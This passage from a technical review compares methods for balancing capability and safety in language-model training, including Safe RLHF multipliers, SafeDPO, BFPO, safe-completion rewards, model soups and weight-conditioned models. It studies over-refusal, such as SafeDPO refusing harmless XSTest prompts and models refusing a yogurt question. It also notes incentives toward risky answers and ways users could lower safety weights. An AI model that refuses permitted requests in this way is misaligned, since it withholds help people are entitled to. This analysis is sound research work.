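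$$\big\lVert (1-\alpha)\nabla L_C + \alpha \nabla L_S \big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \big((1-\alpha)A_C + \alpha A_S\big)^2 \,\Big\lVert \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \Big\rVert^2$$

The last factor doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so PAMA minimizes only the first, which contains two numbers instead of two vectors with billions of entries. The smallest weighted average of two nonnegative numbers is the smaller number. PAMA therefore reinforces each response by the smaller of its two advantages, using a single backward pass.

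Suppose a response has an advantage of 0.8 for capability and 0.3 for safety. PAMA reinforces it with a strength of 0.3. If the safety advantage is instead $-0.5$, PAMA sets that advantage to zero and ignores the response. It also ignores a response that is worse than expected on both objectives, whereas ordinary PPO would make that response less likely. PAMA therefore makes harmful answers less likely only by making better answers more likely.

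He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-critical point, but the proof treats the policy as a single probability. For one response, the gradients of both objectives are multiples of the same vector, so they can conflict only by differing in sign. A batch also allows compromises between responses, which the proof doesn't cover. Suppose one response has advantages of 1 for capability and $-0.2$ for safety, another has $-0.2$ and 1, and the two depend on different parameters. MGDA would reinforce both responses, improving both objectives, but PAMA would ignore them and stop at a point that isn't Pareto-critical.

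PAMA also saves less computation than its paper suggests. He and Maghsudi call MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad infeasible for large models because combining 10 gradients with 10 billion entries takes about $10^{12}$ operations, while PAMA needs 10. But a single backward pass through a model of that size, on a batch of 10,000 tokens, takes roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. PAMA mainly saves memory and the additional backward passes. Memory is less of an obstacle when developers train small adapters, as He and Maghsudi did with their 7-billion-parameter model, because the gradients then cover only the adapters. Chen and colleagues ran RACO on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight high-end graphics processors.

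## Should safety be a required minimum instead of a weighted objective?

Most of the methods so far need a weight from the developer, and the others choose one themselves. A developer may find it easier to say what the result should be: the most capable model whose safety score is at least some number $b$. In symbols, the problem is

$$\max_\theta\; J_C(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_S(\theta) \ge b$$

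If models A, B and C have (capability, safety) scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), any safety minimum $b$ above 0 and up to 0.4 selects C, because A isn't safe enough and B is less capable than C. No weighted sum of the two scores selects C.

A required minimum can select any Pareto-optimal model $P$, whatever the shape of the front. If the developer sets the minimum $b$ to $P$'s safety score, no model that meets it can be more capable than $P$, because such a model would dominate $P$. Units matter less than for a weighted sum, since multiplying every capability score by 100 doesn't change which model is selected. But a model scoring (0.4, 0.3) would tie with C at $b = 0.3$, so the developer should break ties in favour of safety.

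The drawback of a minimum is that it gives no credit for safety beyond $b$. If $b = 9$, a model with a capability of 7.00 and a safety of 9.0 ranks above one with 6.99 and 9.9. Most developers would choose the second model, which also scores higher under a weighted sum with equal weights.

### A weight that training adjusts

Gradient training needs a single quantity to raise, and the Lagrangian provides one:

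$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = J_C(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(J_S(\theta) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose an opponent sees the model and then picks $\lambda$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ as low as possible. If the model falls short of $b$, the opponent can push $\mathcal{L}$ down without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the model meets $b$, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_C$. The model that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

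In practice, training improves the model for the current $\lambda$ and then adjusts $\lambda$ with a step of size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \alpha\,(J_S(\theta) - b)\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximizing $\mathcal{L}$ is the same as maximizing a weighted sum with $w = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The weight on safety rises while the model is less safe than required and falls when it is safer than required. In the earlier example of a prompt with one capable and one safe response, suppose the KL penalty is $\beta = 0.1$ and the developer wants the safe response at least 30% of the time. Training settles at $\lambda = 1 + 0.1 \ln(0.3/0.7) \approx 0.92$ without the developer having to work out this value.

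Some fixed weighted sum gives the same result if the attainable set is convex and some policy's safety exceeds $b$ (Slater's condition). As an earlier section showed, policies that choose responses at random and earn average rewards form a convex set. For these policies, adjusting the multiplier finds the right weight but doesn't reach any model that a weighted sum would miss. If several models tie at that weight, as on a straight front, the minimum also determines which one to choose.

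On a dented front, C still solves the constrained problem, but the multiplier method doesn't find it. With $b = 0.3$, the Lagrangian is $1 - 0.3\lambda$ for A, $0.7\lambda$ for B and $0.4 + 0.1\lambda$ for C. A has the highest value when $\lambda$ is below 1, and B when it is above 1. Because A is less safe than required and B is safer, $\lambda$ rises past 1 while the model is at A and falls again once it reaches B. Training keeps switching between them, spending about 70% of its steps at A. Choosing between A and B at random in the same proportions would score (0.7, 0.3) on average, which meets the minimum and is more capable than C. But a developer who needs a single model gets A or B, depending on when training stops.

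A penalty that applies only when safety is below the minimum avoids this. If training maximizes $J_C - K \max(0,\, b - J_S)$, C scores highest for any $K$ above 2. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper from Peking University, brought the multiplier method to RLHF, with helpfulness instead of capability as the objective. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings to train a cost model, which scores more harmful responses higher.

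A limit on the cost needs a meaningful zero, which rankings can't provide, because adding a constant to every score leaves all the rankings unchanged. The cost model therefore also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, so that unsafe responses get positive costs and safe ones get negative costs. The policy then maximized the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit $\tau$. The multiplier followed the rule

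$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar c - \tau)$$

where $\bar c$ is a moving average of recent costs. Using the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two, so the average response had to be well on the safe side.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and from the second round they added prompts that had provoked harmful responses. On their test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. People also found the final model more helpful. The improvement reflects the whole procedure, including three rounds of new data, so it doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed.

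A more direct comparison used seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Training with weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but GPT-4 judged that these improved less than the model trained with a multiplier.

In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should do as well as one that changes during training. The best weight may have been between those tested, or changing the weight during training may have helped the model reach a better solution. Retraining with the weight fixed at the final multiplier would help distinguish these explanations. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later used the same update rule for models that handle images as well as text.

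### Why the multiplier oscillates

The safety score affects the multiplier, and the multiplier affects the safety score, so both can overshoot. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a bilinear problem. In its simplest form it has two numbers. Let $x$ be the model's safety above or below the minimum, and let $y$ be the multiplier's distance above or below its correct value. A multiplier that is too high raises safety, and excess safety lowers the multiplier:

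$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \alpha x$$

The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both updates use the old values, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the point circles the solution about one and a half times in 100 steps and ends up 1.64 times as far away as it started.

The average of those 100 points is much closer, about 0.26 times the starting distance. Running longer with the same step size would eventually make the average worse, because the circles keep growing. Taking 10,000 steps of size 0.01 instead brings the average to within 0.03. But developers normally release the last model, and averaging a network's parameters isn't the same as averaging its policies.

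This example is less stable than real RLHF. If the multiplier update uses the new value of $x$, the cycle continues but stops growing. A KL penalty also restrains the policy. If it adds the term $-\alpha\beta x$ to the first update, the point spirals inward whenever $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$.

Li and colleagues add a correction called optimism, which replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with a forecast of the next one, $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. The forecast assumes that the gradient will change again by the same amount as it just did. In the two-number example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times the starting distance with this correction and 1.64 times without it.

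They prove that with this kind of correction, the last policy and the last multiplier both approach the solution, and that a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes Slater's condition and bounded rewards. It also assumes that the policy can give each response any probability independently of the others, which a neural network can't do. For networks, they prove only that training comes within some distance of the solution. That distance depends on errors in the updates and on the smallest probability the policy gives any response, which is tiny for long texts.

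Their experiments use large steps. In a toy problem with two responses and a KL penalty, the standard method diverged with a step size of 0.6, but with step sizes below about 0.24 it would have converged once it was near the solution.

They also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. To make the standard method unstable, they raised the policy's learning rate to about five times its value in the original work and the multiplier's to more than twelve times. The corrected version, which forecast only the multiplier's gradient, met the minimum and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. So the correction helps when steps are large, but smaller steps might have solved the same problem more slowly. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that multiplier methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly.

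### What an average minimum permits

*Safe RLHF* starts from the requirement that no response have a positive cost. It then limits the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every response. Very safe answers can therefore offset dangerous ones. If nine refusals have a cost of −1 each, a tenth response with a cost of 9 still leaves the average at zero.

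Counting each response as either safe or unsafe prevents this kind of offsetting, but the result still depends on the mix of prompts. If 1% of the prompts are harmful, a model can answer all of them and still give safe responses 99% of the time. When the constraint allows some unsafe responses, maximizing capability can also favor the more harmful ones. Suppose that answering a question about weapons raises the reward by 5, answering one about shoplifting raises it by 1, and each counts as one unsafe response. If the constraint allows only one of these answers, the best policy answers the question about weapons.

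Some researchers keep a single overall limit but make it stricter, without forbidding any particular response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the original method doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds such a guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions another method, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average.

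### Putting safety first in each comparison

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the stricter problem. Its exact solution gives every unsafe response a probability of zero and treats the safe ones as ordinary RLHF would:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

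This is like giving unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity, so a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one. A developer can therefore reorder the preference data and run ordinary DPO on it, without a cost model or a multiplier. An optional extra term widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses.

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ranking. Its method, BFPO, fits the policy to a numerical target for each pair of responses. The target is positive if the policy should favour the more helpful response.

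| More helpful response | Less helpful response | SafeDPO | BFPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Prefers the more helpful one | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | Prefers the more helpful one | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops the pair | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Prefers the less helpful one | −1 |

The two methods differ when both responses in a pair are unsafe. BFPO favours the less helpful response, since detailed instructions for a crime do more harm than vague ones. With SafeDPO, the model learns nothing from such a pair, even though it needs training on prompts that drew two unsafe responses.

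SafeDPO's strictness makes the model refuse more. On XSTest, it responded safely to all 200 unsafe prompts but wholly or partly refused 12.4% of the 250 harmless ones. A model trained with the method from *Safe RLHF* responded safely to 84.5% of the unsafe prompts and wholly or partly refused 3.2% of the harmless ones. In a human evaluation on 100 other questions, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.943 and 0.932 for safety and 0.499 and 0.497 for helpfulness. So the guarantee for the exact solution doesn't fully hold for the trained network, which never gives a response a probability of exactly zero.

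Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on helpfulness data, safety data or a mixture of both. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge responses to instructions, and safety by the share of harmless responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful ones.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data | 4.3 | 96.9% |
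| DPO, mixture | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, mixture | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO, mixture | 13.3 | 95.2% |

BFPO is nearly as safe as training on safety data alone, and three times as helpful. But most of its advantage over DPO on the mixed data probably doesn't come from its ranking. IPO, a variant of DPO, ranks the data in the same simple way as DPO but fits each pair to a fixed target with the same kind of squared loss as BFPO. It already produces 89.8% harmless responses.

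### Multiplying safety and helpfulness

BFPO is closely related to training on a reward that multiplies the two objectives. Let $s$ be the probability that people judge a response safe, $\bar s$ the average of $s$ over the model's responses to that prompt, and $h$ the probability that people find the response more helpful than another of the model's responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that fitting the BFPO targets, before the method subtracts 0.5 from each, is equivalent to RLHF with the reward $(s + \bar s)(h + \tfrac12)$.

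By itself, this reward doesn't always rank safe responses above unsafe ones. If 80% of the responses to a prompt are safe, the most helpful unsafe response gets $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, while the least helpful safe one gets $1.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Subtracting 0.5 from the targets changes the first factor to $s + \bar s - 1$. The unsafe response then gets −0.3 and the safe one gets 0.4.

OpenAI used a simpler product to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

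The new method, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the request. Each response $i$ earns

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $s_i$ runs from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h_i$ runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. A dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a very safe answer to another prompt can't make up for it.

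If the scores of A, B and C apply to every response, maximizing the product also selects C. Each response from C has a product of $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, while each response from A, B or any random mixture of the two has a product of 0.

However, the product still lets helpfulness make up for lower safety instead of setting a minimum for safety. A response with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.5$ gets the same reward as a fully safe one with $h = 0.5$. Training may also favor risky answers. If a detailed answer with $h = 1$ has a 60% chance of passing as fully safe and a 40% chance of counting as a serious violation, its average reward is 0.6, while a cautious answer with $h = 0.5$ and no risk gets only 0.5.

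To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that resembled o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, and differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer than the other model when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. Its safe responses to malicious prompts also scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

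Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the models on 2,000 prompts:

| Model | Safe responses | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. Among unsafe responses to prompts related to biological weapons, a grader model rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method.

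Even the controlled pair of models doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying $h$ and $s$. The safe-completion model also learned from different example responses, and it was compared with a refusal-trained model, not one trained on a weighted sum of $h$ and $s$. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the grading scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. A weighted sum that also rewarded helpful refusals might have done as well.

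### Minimums based on estimates

Maximizing capability only requires estimates that rank policies correctly, but enforcing a safety minimum, $J_S \ge b$, requires estimates that are close to the true values. If a policy's safety is overestimated, it can appear to meet the minimum during training and still fall below $b$ in use.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) presents MOPO, a method that maximizes one objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. It works directly from comparisons between responses. With a safety minimum of 0.6, responses from the policy being trained must win at least 60% of safety comparisons with responses from a fixed policy.

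MOPO applies the minimum to a pessimistic estimate, which it gets by reweighting the data to make the policy look as bad as possible within a set KL distance. On synthetic problems with known Pareto fronts, its policies came close to the front only when the minimums were well chosen. A minimum so low that the policy would meet it anyway has no effect on the result.

A policy can also break a limit during training, which matters for a robot or an agent that learns by acting in the real world. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm can, with high probability, keep every policy it tries within the limits. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of uncertain rewards and pessimistic estimates of uncertain costs. After $T$ rounds, its distance from the best safe trade-off is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

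The proof requires a finite number of situations and actions, and a known policy that meets every limit with room to spare. If no such policy is known, the total violation stays below a constant instead of being zero. The limits apply to expected harm, so a policy that meets them can still cause harm in a particular case. For a chat model, refusing every request might serve as the known safe policy, but the number of possible conversations is far too large for this kind of algorithm.

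### Who sets the minimum, and what if no model meets it?

In these experiments, the researchers set the limit themselves, as they would any other training setting. OpenAI makes the equivalent decision partly in the written content policy that defines a violation. For illegal activities, the policy's test is whether a response would make it materially easier to cause harm.

A regulator or customer could also set $b$ and then check whether the finished model meets it, which isn't possible with a training weight. They would have to agree on the test prompts and the grader too. SafeDPO's model gave safe responses 97% of the time according to a cost model and 100% according to GPT-4, so it would fail a 99% minimum with the first grader and pass with the second.

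The final multiplier $\lambda$ helps in choosing $b$ because raising $b$ by a small amount $\delta$ lowers capability by about $\lambda\delta$, provided the solution changes smoothly. On the front $s = 1 - c^2$ from an earlier section, the multiplier is 1 at $b = 0.75$, 2.5 at $b = 0.96$ and 5 at $b = 0.99$. The same small increase in $b$ therefore lowers capability about five times as much at 0.99 as at 0.75.

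If no model meets the minimum, the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising until capability has almost no effect on training. This can happen suddenly with the update rule from *Safe RLHF*, because $\lambda$ grows faster as it gets larger. With $\alpha = 0.04$, a starting value of 1 and an average cost that stays one point above the limit, $\lambda$ reaches 4.4 after 20 steps and passes 100 seven steps later. A developer can cap the multiplier, but training then becomes a weighted sum with a fixed weight, and the model still misses the minimum.

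A steadily rising multiplier doesn't prove that the minimum is impossible to meet, since the training method may have failed to find a model that meets it. The developer can try a different method, lower $b$ or decide not to release the model.

A chat model can almost always meet a safety minimum, because it can refuse. Kim and colleagues rely on this when they assume that every prompt has a safe response. The greater danger is that the model meets the minimum by refusing too much, so a developer may also want to limit refusals of harmless requests. For agents, the assumption can fail. In the earlier example of the fire, refusing is unsafe, and a faulty dispatch tool might leave the agent with no safe action. A rule that forbids every unsafe action then gives the agent no way to choose the least harmful one.

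## Can one training effort cover the whole range of trade-offs?

Most of the methods so far produce one model per training run, so a developer has to choose the weight or the required minimum before seeing the result. It would often be easier to compare several finished models and pick one. Different uses may also call for different models. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of children, who need an extremely safe assistant, and chemists, who know the hazards of their work and care more about helpfulness.

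The direct way to get a range of models is to repeat the training at different weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trained Llama 2 7B at 11 evenly spaced weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, which took 102 GPU-hours. With a third objective, the same spacing would need 66 runs.

### Averaging the parameters of two models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model for each objective and then average the models' parameters. If $\theta_C$ comes from training on capability alone and $\theta_S$ from training on safety alone, the model for weight $w$ is

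$$\theta(w) = (1-w)\,\theta_C + w\,\theta_S$$

A rewarded soup trains one model per objective and then averages their parameters, whereas a weighted sum averages the rewards before training. With two objectives, the soup takes two training runs, and every model in between then takes almost no extra compute to produce.

Averaging two networks that started from different random parameters usually gives a bad network. Rame and colleagues rely on both runs starting from the same pretrained model and staying close to it. Over such short distances, a network's output changes almost linearly with its parameters, so averaging the parameters nearly averages the outputs. They assume that the soup scores at least $(1-w)J(\theta_C) + wJ(\theta_S)$ on each objective. A developer could get that score on average by choosing between the two models at random, using $\theta_S$ with probability $w$, so a soup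 that scores lower on both objectives is worse than the random choice.

A soup can beat the coin toss and still be well short of the Pareto front. The earlier two-parameter example, with $L_C = \tfrac12[9(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2]$ and $L_S = \tfrac12[(x+1)^2 + (y+1)^2]$, shows this. The capability run ends at $(1, 1)$ and the safety run at $(-1, -1)$. Their average, $(0, 0)$, has a capability loss of 5 and a safety loss of 1, but the point $(0.33, -0.64)$ has lower losses of 3.4 and 0.95. The average does worse because it moves $x$ and $y$ equally, although capability is nine times as sensitive to $x$ as to $y$.

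Rame and colleagues prove that, for quadratic rewards like these, a soup can match the best possible trade-off if both rewards have the same curvature. Otherwise, the possible shortfall grows with $M$, the largest ratio between the two curvatures along any parameter. Suppose each original model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. The halfway soup then scores 0.75 on both, and the best possible equally weighted average of the two rewards is at most 0.03 higher if $M = 2$ and 0.17 higher if $M = 10$.

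They expect soups to do worse when the rewards strongly oppose each other, since the two runs then move further apart. Their experiments fit this. For news summaries, with rewards for completeness and factual accuracy, soups came nearly as close to the ideal scores as weighted sums did. For image captions, weighted sums did better when one reward was METEOR, a measure that worsened the other scores when models were trained on it.

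Helpfulness and harmlessness look more like the METEOR case. On prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, Lee and colleagues found that the two reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way 26% of the time, compared with about 50% for unrelated rewards.

A soup doesn't maximize any particular weighted sum, so it could happen to land in a dent that weighted sums miss. But if the working assumption holds, the soup can't be a model like C, because C lies below the straight line between A and B.

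### Putting the weight inside one model

Panacea trains a single model that takes the desired weight as an input. It leaves each original parameter matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds a small correction. With two objectives, the result is

$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top + s\,(1-w)\, u_C v_C^\top + s\,w\, u_S v_S^\top$$

Training adjusts the $u$ and $v$ vectors and the numbers $\sigma_i$. The eight terms in the sum are the same for every $w$, and only the last two terms depend on it. Training also finds a scale $s$ for each matrix, because the $\sigma_i$ are often thousands of times smaller than the weights in those last two terms.

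At each training step, Panacea draws a random $w$, inserts it into every matrix, and takes a step on the objectives, combined with that same $w$ through either a weighted sum or the Tchebycheff formula. After training, changing $w$ changes the model immediately.

Since the formula is linear in $w$, $W(w)$ is the weighted average $(1-w)W(0) + wW(1)$. Panacea's models therefore lie on a straight line in parameter space, as soups do. But Rame and colleagues train only the two ends of their line, while Panacea also trains the points in between.

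The two-parameter example shows what this can gain and lose. If training draws $w$ evenly between 0 and 1 and may choose any straight line, the best one is $x = 1.14 - 0.92w$, $y = 1 - 2w$. These are the weighted losses:

| Weight on safety $w$ | Best possible | Soup | Trained line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 3.00 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The trained line is much better in the middle but worse at the ends, particularly for a developer who wants the safest model. The soup's middle value improves to 1.67 if a developer tests different mixtures and takes only a sixth of the parameters from the safe model.

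Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole front with either a weighted sum or the Tchebycheff method. They assume that the model can reach the best value for every weight and that its policies can represent every distribution over responses. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, but the first rules out the shortfalls in the table. The second rules out dents in the front, so the theorem doesn't show that Panacea can reach models that a weighted sum misses. The Tchebycheff version could aim for such models if they existed. In the experiments, its hypervolume was slightly lower than the weighted-sum version's.

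These are their hypervolumes for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails:

| Model and training method | Rewarded soups | Panacea, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, RLHF | 517 | 915 |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 519 | 840 |
| Llama 1 7B, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |

The RLHF rows use reward scores and the DPO rows use the share of comparisons the model ranks correctly, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Panacea's advantage is large with RLHF and small with DPO. On Llama 1 with RLHF, its front was better than the front formed by 11 separately trained models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the objectives help each other when they share a model. The separate runs must also have stopped before reaching their best possible weighted sums.

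### A few models that cover every weight

A developer may not need a different model for every weight, because one model can be nearly the best for many of them. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* presents PALM, an algorithm that builds a small set of models, called a portfolio. If $V(w)$ is the highest attainable weighted reward, after any KL penalty, the guarantee is that for every $w$ some model in the portfolio scores at least

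$$(1-\varepsilon)\,V(w) - \delta$$

Alder (9, 2), Birch (7, 6) and Cedar (3, 9), the imaginary models from the first section, cover every weight with no error. Without Birch, the other two fall short of the best score by at most 12%, at $w = 6/13$, where both score 5.8 and Birch scores 6.5. Birch alone falls short by up to 33%.

PALM starts with a grid of weights but trains a model only at weights where the existing models might not be good enough. It can often determine this without training because $V(w)$ is convex, so between any two weights it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those weights. Suppose PALM has found Alder at $w = 0$ and Cedar at $w = 1$, each with a value of 9, so $V(w)$ is at most 9 in between. The better of the two models falls furthest below that limit at $w = 6/13$, so PALM trains there next and finds Birch. At the end, it removes any models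 the portfolio doesn't need.

For two objectives, the proof limits the portfolio to $2\big(2 + \tfrac{6}{\mu}\ln\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big)$ models, where $\varepsilon \le 2\mu$ and $\delta$ shrinks as the developer makes $\mu$ and $\alpha$ smaller. With $\mu = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is about 1,100 models for a relative error of 10% plus $\delta$, which is no practical help. Real portfolios can be far smaller. These are the largest relative shortfalls over 100 random weights in a test of helpfulness and harmlessness:

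| Models in portfolio | PALM | Evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 61% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |

The test mixed the next-token predictions of two existing models, one for each objective, in different proportions, rather than training a new model for each weight. PALM tried eight mixtures and kept the best four, and the comparison used only those four.

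Another test fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for short answers and helpfulness. A portfolio of three models had a worst shortfall of 2.3%, compared with 4.5% for evenly spaced weights. Finding those three models took between 6 and 13 training runs, so a portfolio saves more work in inspecting and serving models than in training them.

PALM selects only weighted-sum solutions, so it can't reach a model like C. Its guarantee also doesn't ensure a useful range of compromises. On a straight front, the two extreme models cover every weight with no error, so the portfolio may contain nothing between them. A developer who wants evenly spaced trade-offs needs a method such as SURF.

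### Do the models follow the requested weight?

Lee and colleagues put the weights in the prompt, with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Their method, MAESTRO, uses reinforcement learning to maximize the weighted sum those weights define, so it too targets only models that a weighted sum can select. During training, it more often samples the weights at which the current model earns the lowest weighted reward.

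They compared it on BeaverTails with soups, Panacea and two other methods. Bone Soups averages models each trained on an uneven mix of both rewards. Rewards-in-Context trains a model by supervised fine-tuning with target scores in the prompt. The last two columns give the average and the lowest weighted reward over the 11 requested weights.

| Method | Computing hours | Hypervolume | Average | Lowest |
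|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.8 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | 18.8 or more | 9.5 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.6 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.7 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.6 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO took about as long as one of the 11 separate runs and did best on every measure. Panacea had a lower hypervolume than soups, the reverse of what Zhong and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, so the conflicting results may come from their implementation.

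The lowest weighted reward is an imperfect measure of how well a model follows the requested weight, because some weights have a lower maximum than others. On the front $s = 1 - c^2$, the highest possible weighted reward is 1 at either extreme weight but only 0.62 at $w = 0.45$. PALM's measure is better in this respect because it compares each model with the best one found for the same weight.

A model can also follow the weight it is given without doing what a person would mean by it. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, models with a high harmlessness weight refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but a different one penalized them. When Lee and colleagues rescored the BeaverTails responses with other reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind.

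Equal changes in weight may not produce equal changes in behaviour either. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* reports how mixed models answered when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With all the weight on one objective, the answer was that it depends on one's perspective. With all the weight on the other, the answer was that it is not wrong. An even split produced almost the same text as full weight on the second objective, but with a 70 to 30 split the answer was that people generally consider it wrong. This is a single prompt, but it shows that the answer at an intermediate weight need not lie between the answers at the extremes.

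### Who may set the weight, and how low?

With MAESTRO, anyone who writes the prompt can set the safety weight. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model lists some at full helpfulness, adds advice about laws and licences at an even split, and refuses at full harmlessness. A user can reasonably choose among these answers. But if the question is how to make a bomb, other people bear the risk, so the user's preference shouldn't determine the answer. Somebody also has to check whether a user who claims to be a chemist really is one before granting a lower safety weight.

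A company could write the sentence that states the weights itself, but a user might type another one with different numbers, and the model would need training to ignore it. With Panacea or a soup, the weight goes into the parameters, so users of an online service can change it only if the company lets them. Releasing the parameters removes this protection. Someone with both ingredients of a soup could use a negative $w$, which moves the model away from the safe one. Rame and colleagues note that negative weights can remove behaviours from a model. A portfolio served online is easier to control, because users can select only the models that the company offers.

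Rame and colleagues support "personalization within bounds", an idea from earlier work, and suggest that models trained on carefully inspected rewards could set the bounds. For a soup, such models could set a minimum safety score. If both ingredients score at least $b$ on safety and the working assumption holds, every average of the two with $w$ between 0 and 1 also scores at least $b$.

A minimum weight on safety is a weaker protection than a minimum safety score, because with a small KL penalty, a change of a few hundredths in the weight can turn a mostly safe model into a mostly unsafe one. With soups and weight-conditioned models, the developer also has to test the whole permitted range of weights, since safety may fall as the safety weight $w$ rises. If each model maximized its weighted sum, safety could never fall as $w$ rose, and testing the model at the lowest permitted weight would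 be enough. Alternatively, the developer could hold safety to a required minimum during training and let users adjust only other qualities, such as humour or length.

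## What did multi-task learning find when weighted sums were properly tuned?

MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad became popular in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a photograph and estimating how far away they are. Claims about training methods are much easier to check in this setting than in RLHF. Researchers can train these networks dozens of times, and most of the tasks have known answers, so scores don't depend on a reward model or a grader. The comparison with safety training is imperfect because these tasks usually have separate outputs, whereas capability and safety are both judged on the same response.

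### The first claims

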